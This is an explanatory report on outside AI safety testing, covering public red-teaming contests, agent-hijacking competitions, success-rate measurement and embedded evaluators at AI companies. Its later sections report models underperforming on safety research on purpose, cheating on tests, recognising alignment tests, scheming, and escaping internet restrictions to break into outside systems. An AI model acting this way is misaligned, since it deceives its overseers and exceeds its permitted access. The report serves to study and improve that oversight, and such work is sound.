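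*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023), which criticizes the claim, gives a much smaller example of how this can happen. There are three solvers, here called Ann, Ben and Cara, and four possible solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The table shows the solution each solver ends up with.

| Starting solution | Points | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
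| a | 25 | b | a | b |
| b | 50 | b | c | b |
| c | 75 | d | c | c |
| d | 100 | d | d | d |
| Average result | | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Ann is the best solver, but 20 copies of Ann would average 75, because they would all get stuck at b. Ann and Ben together always reach d. Starting from a, Ann moves to b, Ben takes over and moves to c, and Ann moves to d. Even Ben and Cara, the two weaker solvers, average 81.25 as a team. Ann and Cara average only 75, because Cara can't get past b either. Ben and Cara have identical scores, so the organisation couldn't tell from a test of individual ability which of them would improve Ann's results.

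Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough group drawn at random from a pool of solvers, with repeats allowed, will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a still larger draw. The theorem assumes that all solvers agree on how good each solution is, and that a single solution is best. It also assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, and that none of them can always find the best one alone. Whenever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the pool must be able to improve on the group's answer. Finally, one solver's solutions must be better on average than any other's.

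In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagines six solvers numbered like the faces of a die, with number 1 as the best. If 50 throws of the die pick a group, it will almost certainly include all six solvers, who by assumption always find the best solution together. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the 50 best performers are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of number 1, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The first group wins because it has the best solver and everybody else. No company can hire 50 copies of one applicant, so Thompson concludes that the theorem does not apply to hiring. She also showed that the theorem is false without a condition that Hong and Page left out, that no two solutions are equally good.

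Thompson's objection to the theorem seems right, but the simulation doesn't depend on the theorem. She got the same result when she repeated the simulation, although groups she made as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, ran it on 1,000 sets of random values, and the random group won 97.6 percent of the time. They reply to Thompson that other researchers have since found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones.

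Grim and colleagues object instead that the values are random, so a method that works well on one circle is no better than any other on the next, and the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, a good method carried over to other problems, as it does for real experts, and groups of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that the models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

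The simulated solvers were also nearly equal in skill. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so picking at random sacrificed little skill. The gap between a lab's engineers and a member of the public who has never used an AI assistant may be much larger. The safer lesson is the one about Ben, that a newcomer is valuable if he can make progress where the staff are stuck. An open call is one way to find such a person when nobody knows in advance who he is.

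### Public tests of AI models

In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, a set of slides about the event, lists 17,469 conversations and 220 students whom one of the organisers flew in from 18 states. KQED reported that the organisers wanted to open companies' red teaming to people who may use AI very differently from those who know it well.

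ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that contestants found it rather hard to trick the chatbots into breaking their own rules but easy to get them to say false things. The companies already knew that their chatbots made things up. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' report, whose authors included people from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested. The authors say they did the analysis independently.

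The White House supported the event, which one of its officials described in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023). However, the format made contestants unlikely to find novel risks. They chose from a board of challenges with set point values, such as 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a particular group, so they had no reason to spend time on a danger that wasn't on the board.

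*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence, one of the DEF CON organisers, held with government partners in late 2024. The first was an online pilot with the US standards agency, NIST, in September and October. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

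These tasks suit a public event because people can recognise a spoiler without special training. Kennedy and colleagues believe that a large and varied crowd covers more possible harms than a company's own team. But they describe the pilot's design in much more detail than its results, and they didn't have a company team do the same tasks for comparison.

The second exercise took place in person at CAMLIS, a security conference, in October 2024. The organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot, much as the Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters from a crowd of volunteers. They worked in two teams to attack office software from four developers, looking for six kinds of risk from a list NIST had published. They also had to say how useful the list was, which gave them a chance to point out what it had missed.

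### Nine countries and their stereotypes

The third exercise, organised by the government agency IMDA, dealt with cultural bias in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives much fuller results. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore to test four models in English and in a language of their own region. Most knew little about AI. Another 308 people took part online in December.

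Before the in-person event, the experts met in online workshops and named the stereotypes that mattered most in their countries. They started from the categories in a widely used English-language test of bias, but India's group added caste as a priority. Vietnamese participants described northerners' reputation for stinginess, and South Koreans described assumptions about how people from different regions vote. Unlike most red-teaming exercises, this one let people from outside the AI companies decide what to look for.

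Participants had to write as an ordinary user would, without trying to hack the model. One asked for a conversation, with suitable names, between three Singaporean men imprisoned for gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean will recognise a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name, each paired with the vice that a stereotype assigns to that group, but a reader in California will see just three names. Questions that sounded positive were also effective at exposing bias. When asked whether people from Seoul or from two other regions were the prettiest, one model chose Seoul.

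When participants thought a response was biased, they flagged it, and annotators decided whether to accept it.

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that participants flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Responses that annotators accepted | 408 | 927 |
| Share accepted | 49% | 67% |
| Who judged them | Staff linked to IMDA | An annotator for each country |

IMDA takes the higher share in regional languages as a sign that models' safeguards are weaker in those languages, but warns that there could be other explanations. The last row of the table shows one possible explanation, since annotators who grew up with a stereotype may recognise it more readily. The participants may also have written better questions in their own languages. The shares cover only responses that someone flagged, so they measure how often the annotators agreed with the participants, not how often the models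 were biased.

IMDA also reports that 86 percent of the successes took a single message. This is partly because the scoring gave three points for a success with one message and one point for a success with three.

A later challenge supports the concern about languages. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that apps tended to leak sooner in languages they weren't tuned for. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official says that many safety tests are in English, although companies increasingly deploy AI in languages such as Thai and Khmer. A lab with English-speaking staff could know about this problem and still be unable to test for it. To test the email assistant, it would need people who write to their families and employers in those languages.

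### A quarter of a million hijacking attempts

The largest open calls are now competitions to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in websites or in emails from strangers.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the main results of one such contest. The security company Gray Swan hosted the contest, and CAISI analysed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI labs. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one succeeded against each model.

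People found far more successful attacks on some models than on others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Some types of attack worked across many tasks and models. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A lab could therefore save money by first testing its own assistant with attacks that have beaten the most robust models elsewhere.

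If the same attack works on many models, someone who is good at hijacking one assistant will probably be good at hijacking the next. Grim and colleagues found that experts usually beat a more diverse group when skill carries over like this. For this kind of search, a lab may do better with 20 people who have won such contests than with 20 members of the public.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

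Attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is a poor basis for ranking models or events when the events count attempts differently or have different targets. In Singapore's first in-person challenge, annotators accepted 60 percent of what participants flagged. In the contest Gray Swan (2025) held with the UK institute that spring, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent. The first rate is about 17 times the second, but it leaves out every attempt that nobody flagged. The targets also differed, with cultural bias in Singapore and 44 harmful actions in Gray Swan's contest.

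Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons have similar problems that are harder to spot. They say a comparison is fair only if both rates estimate the same quantity and do so accurately.

Studies often break the first condition by counting successes differently. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a new attack method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and an older one on 31 percent. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the older one got a single response. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each try will work at least once in 392 tries 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent an older model a set of requests with no trick added, 50 times each, and 83 percent of the requests got at least one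 reply that counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge.

The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. One well-known set of "harmful" requests includes a question about how people who make adult content manage their online presence. Answering it probably doesn't break any company's policy, but it still counts as a successful attack.

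Errors by the judge, who may be a person or another AI model, cause trouble too. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes. The measured rate will then be, on average:

measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Suppose attacks on two email assistants each actually succeed half the time. For the first assistant, the judge correctly labels 90 percent of the successes but also counts 30 percent of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60 percent. The second assistant writes in a different style, and the judge correctly labels 76 percent of the successes and counts 16 percent of the failures as successes. Its measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08, or 46 percent. The second assistant looks much safer, even though the judge is right 80 percent of the time for both.

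Organisers of open calls don't control who turns up or how hard they try. A model with a low rate of successful attacks may be robust, or the best attackers may have spent their time on a different model. A contest can still compare models reasonably well if it gives all entrants the same models, targets and judges, especially if it also hides the models' names, as Singapore's did. Comparing rates between different events or years is much riskier.

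Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible or to reveal what they call "unknown unknowns". A single convincing example is enough for either purpose, so there is no need to calculate a rate.

### Variants of a known failure, and new kinds

Open calls are very good at finding variants of a failure that someone has already identified. CAISI and its partners knew about hijacking before their contest began, and the participants found many ways to do it. This is useful to a lab that has just built a filter for its email assistant, because the filter may stop the 20 attacks its engineers thought of but miss others. When many people search separately and report the same flaws, the lab also gets more than two overlapping lists for a capture-recapture estimate.

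There is much less evidence about new kinds of failure. Bug bounties reward bugs that are new to the company, but these are often familiar kinds of mistakes in new places. For years, one of the most commonly reported bugs has been cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run his code. Most of the AI events set the categories in advance and gave points for findings that fit them. Even in Singapore, where participants had helped choose the categories, only 127 of the 1,335 accepted responses came under "unique challenges", the heading for concerns outside the four main kinds of bias. None of these exercises compared the crowd's findings with a list that the developers had written beforehand.

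Wired reported in 2025 that a small group of testers at the CAMLIS conference had found 139 novel ways to make AI systems misbehave, according to an unreleased government report. Without the developers' own lists of known failures, we can't tell how many of these were new to the developers or how many were variants of one another.

The other event was DEF CON's August 2024 challenge, in which 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to a winner's account in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers asked for flaws that were missing from the model card, the developer's public description of what a model is supposed to do. A panel that included people from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports showed that the documentation needed to change, and paid for those. This rewards people for reporting flaws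 the developer hasn't documented publicly, although the developer may already know about them.

The lab with the email assistant could improve on this by having its staff write a list of failure modes and seal it before the call opens. It could pay most of the prize money for working attacks, merging duplicates as in the risk workshop. It could keep the rest for harms that aren't on the list, and for these accept a clear description instead of a working attack. Someone who has left a violent partner could then win a prize for one paragraph about email summaries that appear on a tablet the partner still has.

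## Evaluators given access inside AI companies

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. People who enter a public contest test whatever the company gives them, but a third-party evaluator can negotiate for more, such as an unreleased model, internal documents or desks in the company's offices. Outsiders often waste hours because they don't know the system, and this access should help. It also makes evaluators depend on the company for nearly everything they see.

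### Model, documents and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They describe four levels of access to the model:

| Level | What evaluators can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product as customers do | Failures that users may already have met |
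| Black-box | Question an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Many dangerous abilities, and ways past the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal numbers, such as the probability of each next word, and retrain the model on their own examples | Rare behaviour, and abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out |
| White-box | Also see and change the model's internal workings | Behaviour that may never appear in its replies |

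Seeing the probabilities helps evaluators estimate how often a rare failure will happen. Suppose the email assistant empties the inbox whenever it writes a certain three-word command. In a given situation, it has a 1 percent chance of writing the first word, then a 20 percent chance of adding the second and a 5 percent chance of adding the third. The chance of the whole command is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 10,000. An evaluator with grey-box access can calculate this immediately. One who can only read replies would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the command at least once. But the calculation only works for a command someone has thought to check, so it helps evaluators estimate the likelihood of known failure modes more than it helps them find new ones.

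Evaluators may interpret a result differently if they can read a model's reasoning traces, the notes it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. To see whether the model would do badly on purpose, Apollo set up a situation in which high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of these runs, its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the runs in the comparison condition. Without the traces, Apollo could have reported only the correct answers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model that can recognise tests could behave well in them and differently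 afterwards, so evaluators increasingly need to look inside models as well.

A company can share information about its training data, the set-up in which the model will run, its safeguards and its own test results. An evaluator would learn from a description of the email assistant's set-up that it files mail overnight, and from the test results what the lab had never tried. Companies may share very little of this. In one case, OpenAI simply assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, although METR could have judged this for itself if it had been given full reports and transcripts.

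Reading a lab's documents may also make outsiders think more like insiders, as one of the red-teaming researchers interviewed in China warned. A lab can avoid this by asking evaluators to list failure modes themselves before they open the documents.

The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but evaluators often get less. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they rarely have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Computing budgets also limit what evaluators can find. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text on simulated hacking tasks, their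 performance rose by up to 59 percent and was still improving at the highest budget.

Starting early doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers keep changing the model. The UK institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem before launch. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

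Charnock and colleagues recommend more access for models that make a large jump in ability and less for minor updates. This is reasonable, but they based it on earlier research and current practice, not on an experiment that gave some evaluators more access than others and counted what each group found. A lab could run that experiment by giving two teams from the same evaluator equal time with the email assistant, but giving internal documents to only one of them.

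### Testing a model, or checking the company's own tests

OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outsiders use their own methods to reach their own conclusions about a model, from methodology reviews, in which outsiders check the company's methods and evidence. It chose a review for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. The main worry was that a malicious user could retrain the models to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so OpenAI tested this by retraining them itself. Few organisations outside the leading labs could have repeated such a large experiment, so outside assessors instead spent several weeks studying the methods and results and recommended changes.

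According to the model card OpenAI published with gpt-oss, reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. For instance, it added training examples about fixing laboratory procedures and a new test on the same subject that the models could not have seen.

OpenAI rejected a recommendation to stop using an older laboratory test in its risk thresholds. The reviewers thought the test covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. The company replied that no other test gave the same information and that it did not want to change its criteria just before a release. It also declined to rerun every evaluation with a set-up that makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little gain.

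The accepted changes probably gave OpenAI a better estimate of a danger it had already identified. A review like this is less likely to find a danger the company has no test for, because the reviewers start from the company's methods. The review left an unusually clear record of what outsiders suggested, although it doesn't show which of the 11 changes OpenAI's staff would have made anyway.

Independent evaluators aren't always free to publish what they find. METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning traces and to a version without safeguards when it tested the model in June 2026. It found that the model cheated on tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, so any estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post reporting this. They approved this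 unflattering result, but readers can't tell whether they removed any others.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR got better terms a few months earlier. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in their own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission.

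Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also provided private information about what the models could do, how staff used and oversaw them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies and METR divided control as follows:

| Decision | Who made it |
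|---|---|
| Whether to stay in the pilot | Each company, until it approved the use of its private information |
| Which private information to publish | The company it came from |
| Whether to tell readers about a redaction | METR, which did so only if it thought the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| What the public report concluded | METR |

The companies saw a draft a week before publication. METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but did not need their approval.

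A company could also leave the pilot without a public announcement. The public report names four participants, but readers can't know whether a fifth dropped out. This could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join such a scheme, four have serious problems, and two of those four leave. Readers would then see problems at two companies out of eight, or 25 percent, when the figure for all ten is 40 percent.

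METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One commenter under the summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims it couldn't defend seems fair, but the lack of criticism of a particular company is not much evidence in its favour.

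METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

People had worried about rogue AI agents for years, so this was mainly a judgement about how likely a known danger had become. But it required private information that the four competitors wouldn't readily share with each other. An outsider can collect such information even if it knows less about each company than that company's staff. The pilot doesn't show how much this improved the companies' foresight, because nobody recorded what their staff had believed about the risk beforehand.

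### Failures that arise before a model is finished

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for bringing them in much earlier. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI models got past restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A test of the final version could not have caught this failure, because it arose much earlier in development.

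Apollo wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within an AI company and have the same access as its employees. It gives three broader reasons. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before customers get it. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures and controls, which an evaluator can't examine by questioning a model from outside. And models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

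The argument about timing is hard to dispute. It is much less certain that embedded evaluators would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI's own employees had the same access and did not prevent it. Evaluators would have needed to think of something the staff had missed, or to push harder for a precaution the staff had already considered. Apollo also does this kind of work, so it has an interest in companies agreeing to more of it.

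Evaluators who have worked on site provide a little evidence. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of its internal safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems and says it identified several previously unknown problems. This is better evidence that the problems were new than most red-team reports provide. But as far as anyone has reported, Anthropic did not give one of its own employees the same task and three weeks to do it, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

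METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An agreement made before the incident might have given them better access, and Charnock and colleagues recommend settling such terms in advance. They also want evaluators to work inside companies continuously, as inspectors do in some other industries, and to be able to pursue unexpected findings.

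### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four partners, which are Apollo, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab).

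Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each organisation's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others at length.

| Partner | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
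| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

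METR's task comes closest to an open search for unknown failures, because OpenAI asks it to look for failures that existing tests may have missed. Apollo will test four claims written in advance, including one that training did not encourage models to subvert control. Transluce starts from OpenAI's tests, much as the gpt-oss reviewers did, but it can also use some of its own.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The public report will list the requests and OpenAI's responses, so readers will at least know about any requests OpenAI refused.

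Both Apollo and Transluce accept limits on what they publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

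These limits affect what the public learns more than what OpenAI learns, because OpenAI can read findings that nobody else sees. Limits on access are a more serious problem for the company's own foresight. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints about access from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees, Von Arx said, help outside researchers find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

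OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It also said evaluators can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but that it expects broader access for a follow-up in early 2027.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Its November description had offered Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" in the first stage, which sounds like more than one, but did not say how many or which parts of their training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI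 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

An agreement that lets a company choose the scope after the evaluators arrive can undo much of the benefit of embedding them. A lab that wants outsiders to examine its email assistant could avoid a dispute over scope by naming in the contract the versions, records and staff they can access, and giving them a fixed number of days to examine whatever they like.

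### What employees notice first

OpenAI's staff found one recent failure through their ordinary work. They saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when it described the work as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

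Measuring the gap would not have been difficult for an outsider who suspected it. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two completion rates, the number of items needed in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing success rates of 16 and 10 percent takes about 490 items in each condition, or somewhat more if success on one item makes success on others more likely. Evaluators can run a test of that size within a short visit. It was harder to suspect that the description of the work mattered. Employees had used the model every day and knew what good work from it looked like, while a visitor might have concluded that the tasks were too hard.

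When a model keeps giving up, employees probably complain to each other about it before anyone investigates, and Slack is an obvious place to do so. Evaluators who could read those complaints might recognise a pattern that busy employees had dismissed as a series of annoyances, so Von Arx's point about Slack is about more than status.

Internal tests can also reveal failures they weren't designed to find. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only on Slack. It got past the restrictions on its internet access and also published them on a public website. Earlier models would have stopped when they met such restrictions. The exercise was about training a small language model efficiently, so an outsider testing for dangerous behaviour might never have chosen it.

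These examples support using insiders, but only partly as a way to anticipate failures. In both cases the model had already misbehaved, though inside the company rather than among its customers. Neither example shows that employees had predicted the failure.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, accepts that developers have substantially more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly build up. In Apollo's view, outsiders contribute specialist knowledge of how models come to deceive people, which differs from the skills needed to build models. One evaluator can develop that knowledge and apply it at several companies. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the necessary data or expertise. This is an argument for pairing the two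 groups, since an employee could tell Apollo which behaviour seems odd, and Apollo could say whether it has seen something similar elsewhere.

### What outside testing costs

Evaluators take up employees' time, because someone has to set up accounts, explain the system, supervise access and check the findings. If six evaluators keep two engineers busy for four months, the lab gives up whatever those engineers would have found otherwise. A fair comparison between outsiders and additional insiders should account for this lost work.

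Access can also expose a company's secrets. An evaluator who can examine a model's safeguards learns how to get past them, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. These measures also take time, and some make it harder to follow up on a surprising result.

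Outside tests can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests, where they could affect real targets. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of the test settings, the controls around them and the models' growing abilities. A model's safeguards are sometimes lowered for such tests to find out the worst it can do, so the access that makes a test more informative can also make it more dangerous. The same problem can arise in a company's own tests, as it did at OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident. But each additional organisation that runs powerful models needs its own reliable controls, and a small evaluator may have fewer people to build them.

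For the email assistant, the lab could give evaluators an offline copy with an inbox of invented messages. That would protect real users but make the test less like ordinary use, and Summer Yue's agent misbehaved only after she connected it to her real inbox. The lab could start with the invented inbox, then move to the real accounts of a few volunteers, with complete backups and sending switched off.

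## What AI companies did with outsiders' findings

Suppose outside evaluators discover that the email assistant will tell a friendly stranger where its user now lives. The lab has learned about the failure before it harmed anyone, but users are no safer until somebody fixes the assistant.

Outsiders can find more failure modes than employees but lead to fewer fixes if the lab acts on a smaller share of their findings. In the hypothetical risk workshop, ten outsiders named 12 new failure modes and ten extra employees named six. Suppose the lab fixes three quarters of the employees' findings, because employees know which engineer to ask and can keep asking, but only a quarter of the outsiders'. The employees' findings then lead to four or five fixes, and the outsiders' lead to three.

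### From 449 reports to 25 responses

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that companies across the AI industry had taken up outsiders' findings. They collected 449 reports on leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

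The researchers kept the 211 findings that were adverse, rested on evidence about an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. A company can hardly dismiss such findings as unimportant, since they meet its own industry's standards. But the frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, so the last criterion probably excluded everyday harms such as a leaked address.

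Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly, with explicit attribution. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent.

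Governments did little more. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case.

Some of the 154 may have been too recent for companies to have responded. For a report from August 2026, a company had at most about three months before the study came out.

### Fixes that nobody announces

The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond to outsiders' findings. This is a narrower claim than saying that companies ignored 86 percent of the risks. A company may fix a weakness quietly because describing it would help attackers, or because its lawyers don't want it to admit that the weakness existed. It may also retrain a model for several reasons at once, so that no one change corresponds to a single report.

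For 25 of the 179 findings, or about 14 percent, companies both acted and documented the action in the way the researchers required. Companies may have acted on other findings without documenting it that way, so 14 percent is a minimum. If they documented only half of their actions as required, for example, they acted on about 28 percent of the findings.

| Share of fixes that companies documented | Share of findings they acted on |
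|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

Nobody knows *d*, so the public record alone can't rule out any row. The last row is hard to believe, because it would mean that companies acted on every finding but didn't take public credit for six out of seven fixes. Even if they acted on only half of the findings, they must have left more than 70 percent of their fixes undocumented.

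Researchers could narrow down the share of findings that companies acted on by picking 40 of the 154 at random and asking the companies, in confidence, for evidence of a fix. If the companies provided evidence for 20, they had probably acted on between 45 and 70 percent of all 179 findings. Researchers could also rerun the original tests on current models to identify failures that still happen and therefore have not had an effective fix, public or private.

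A documented response to an outsider's finding may not be effective. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to the model's readiness to obey harmful instructions, and said that later training had reduced the problem. It also wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. Apollo had not retested the final version, according to Anthropic, so no outsider had confirmed the fix.

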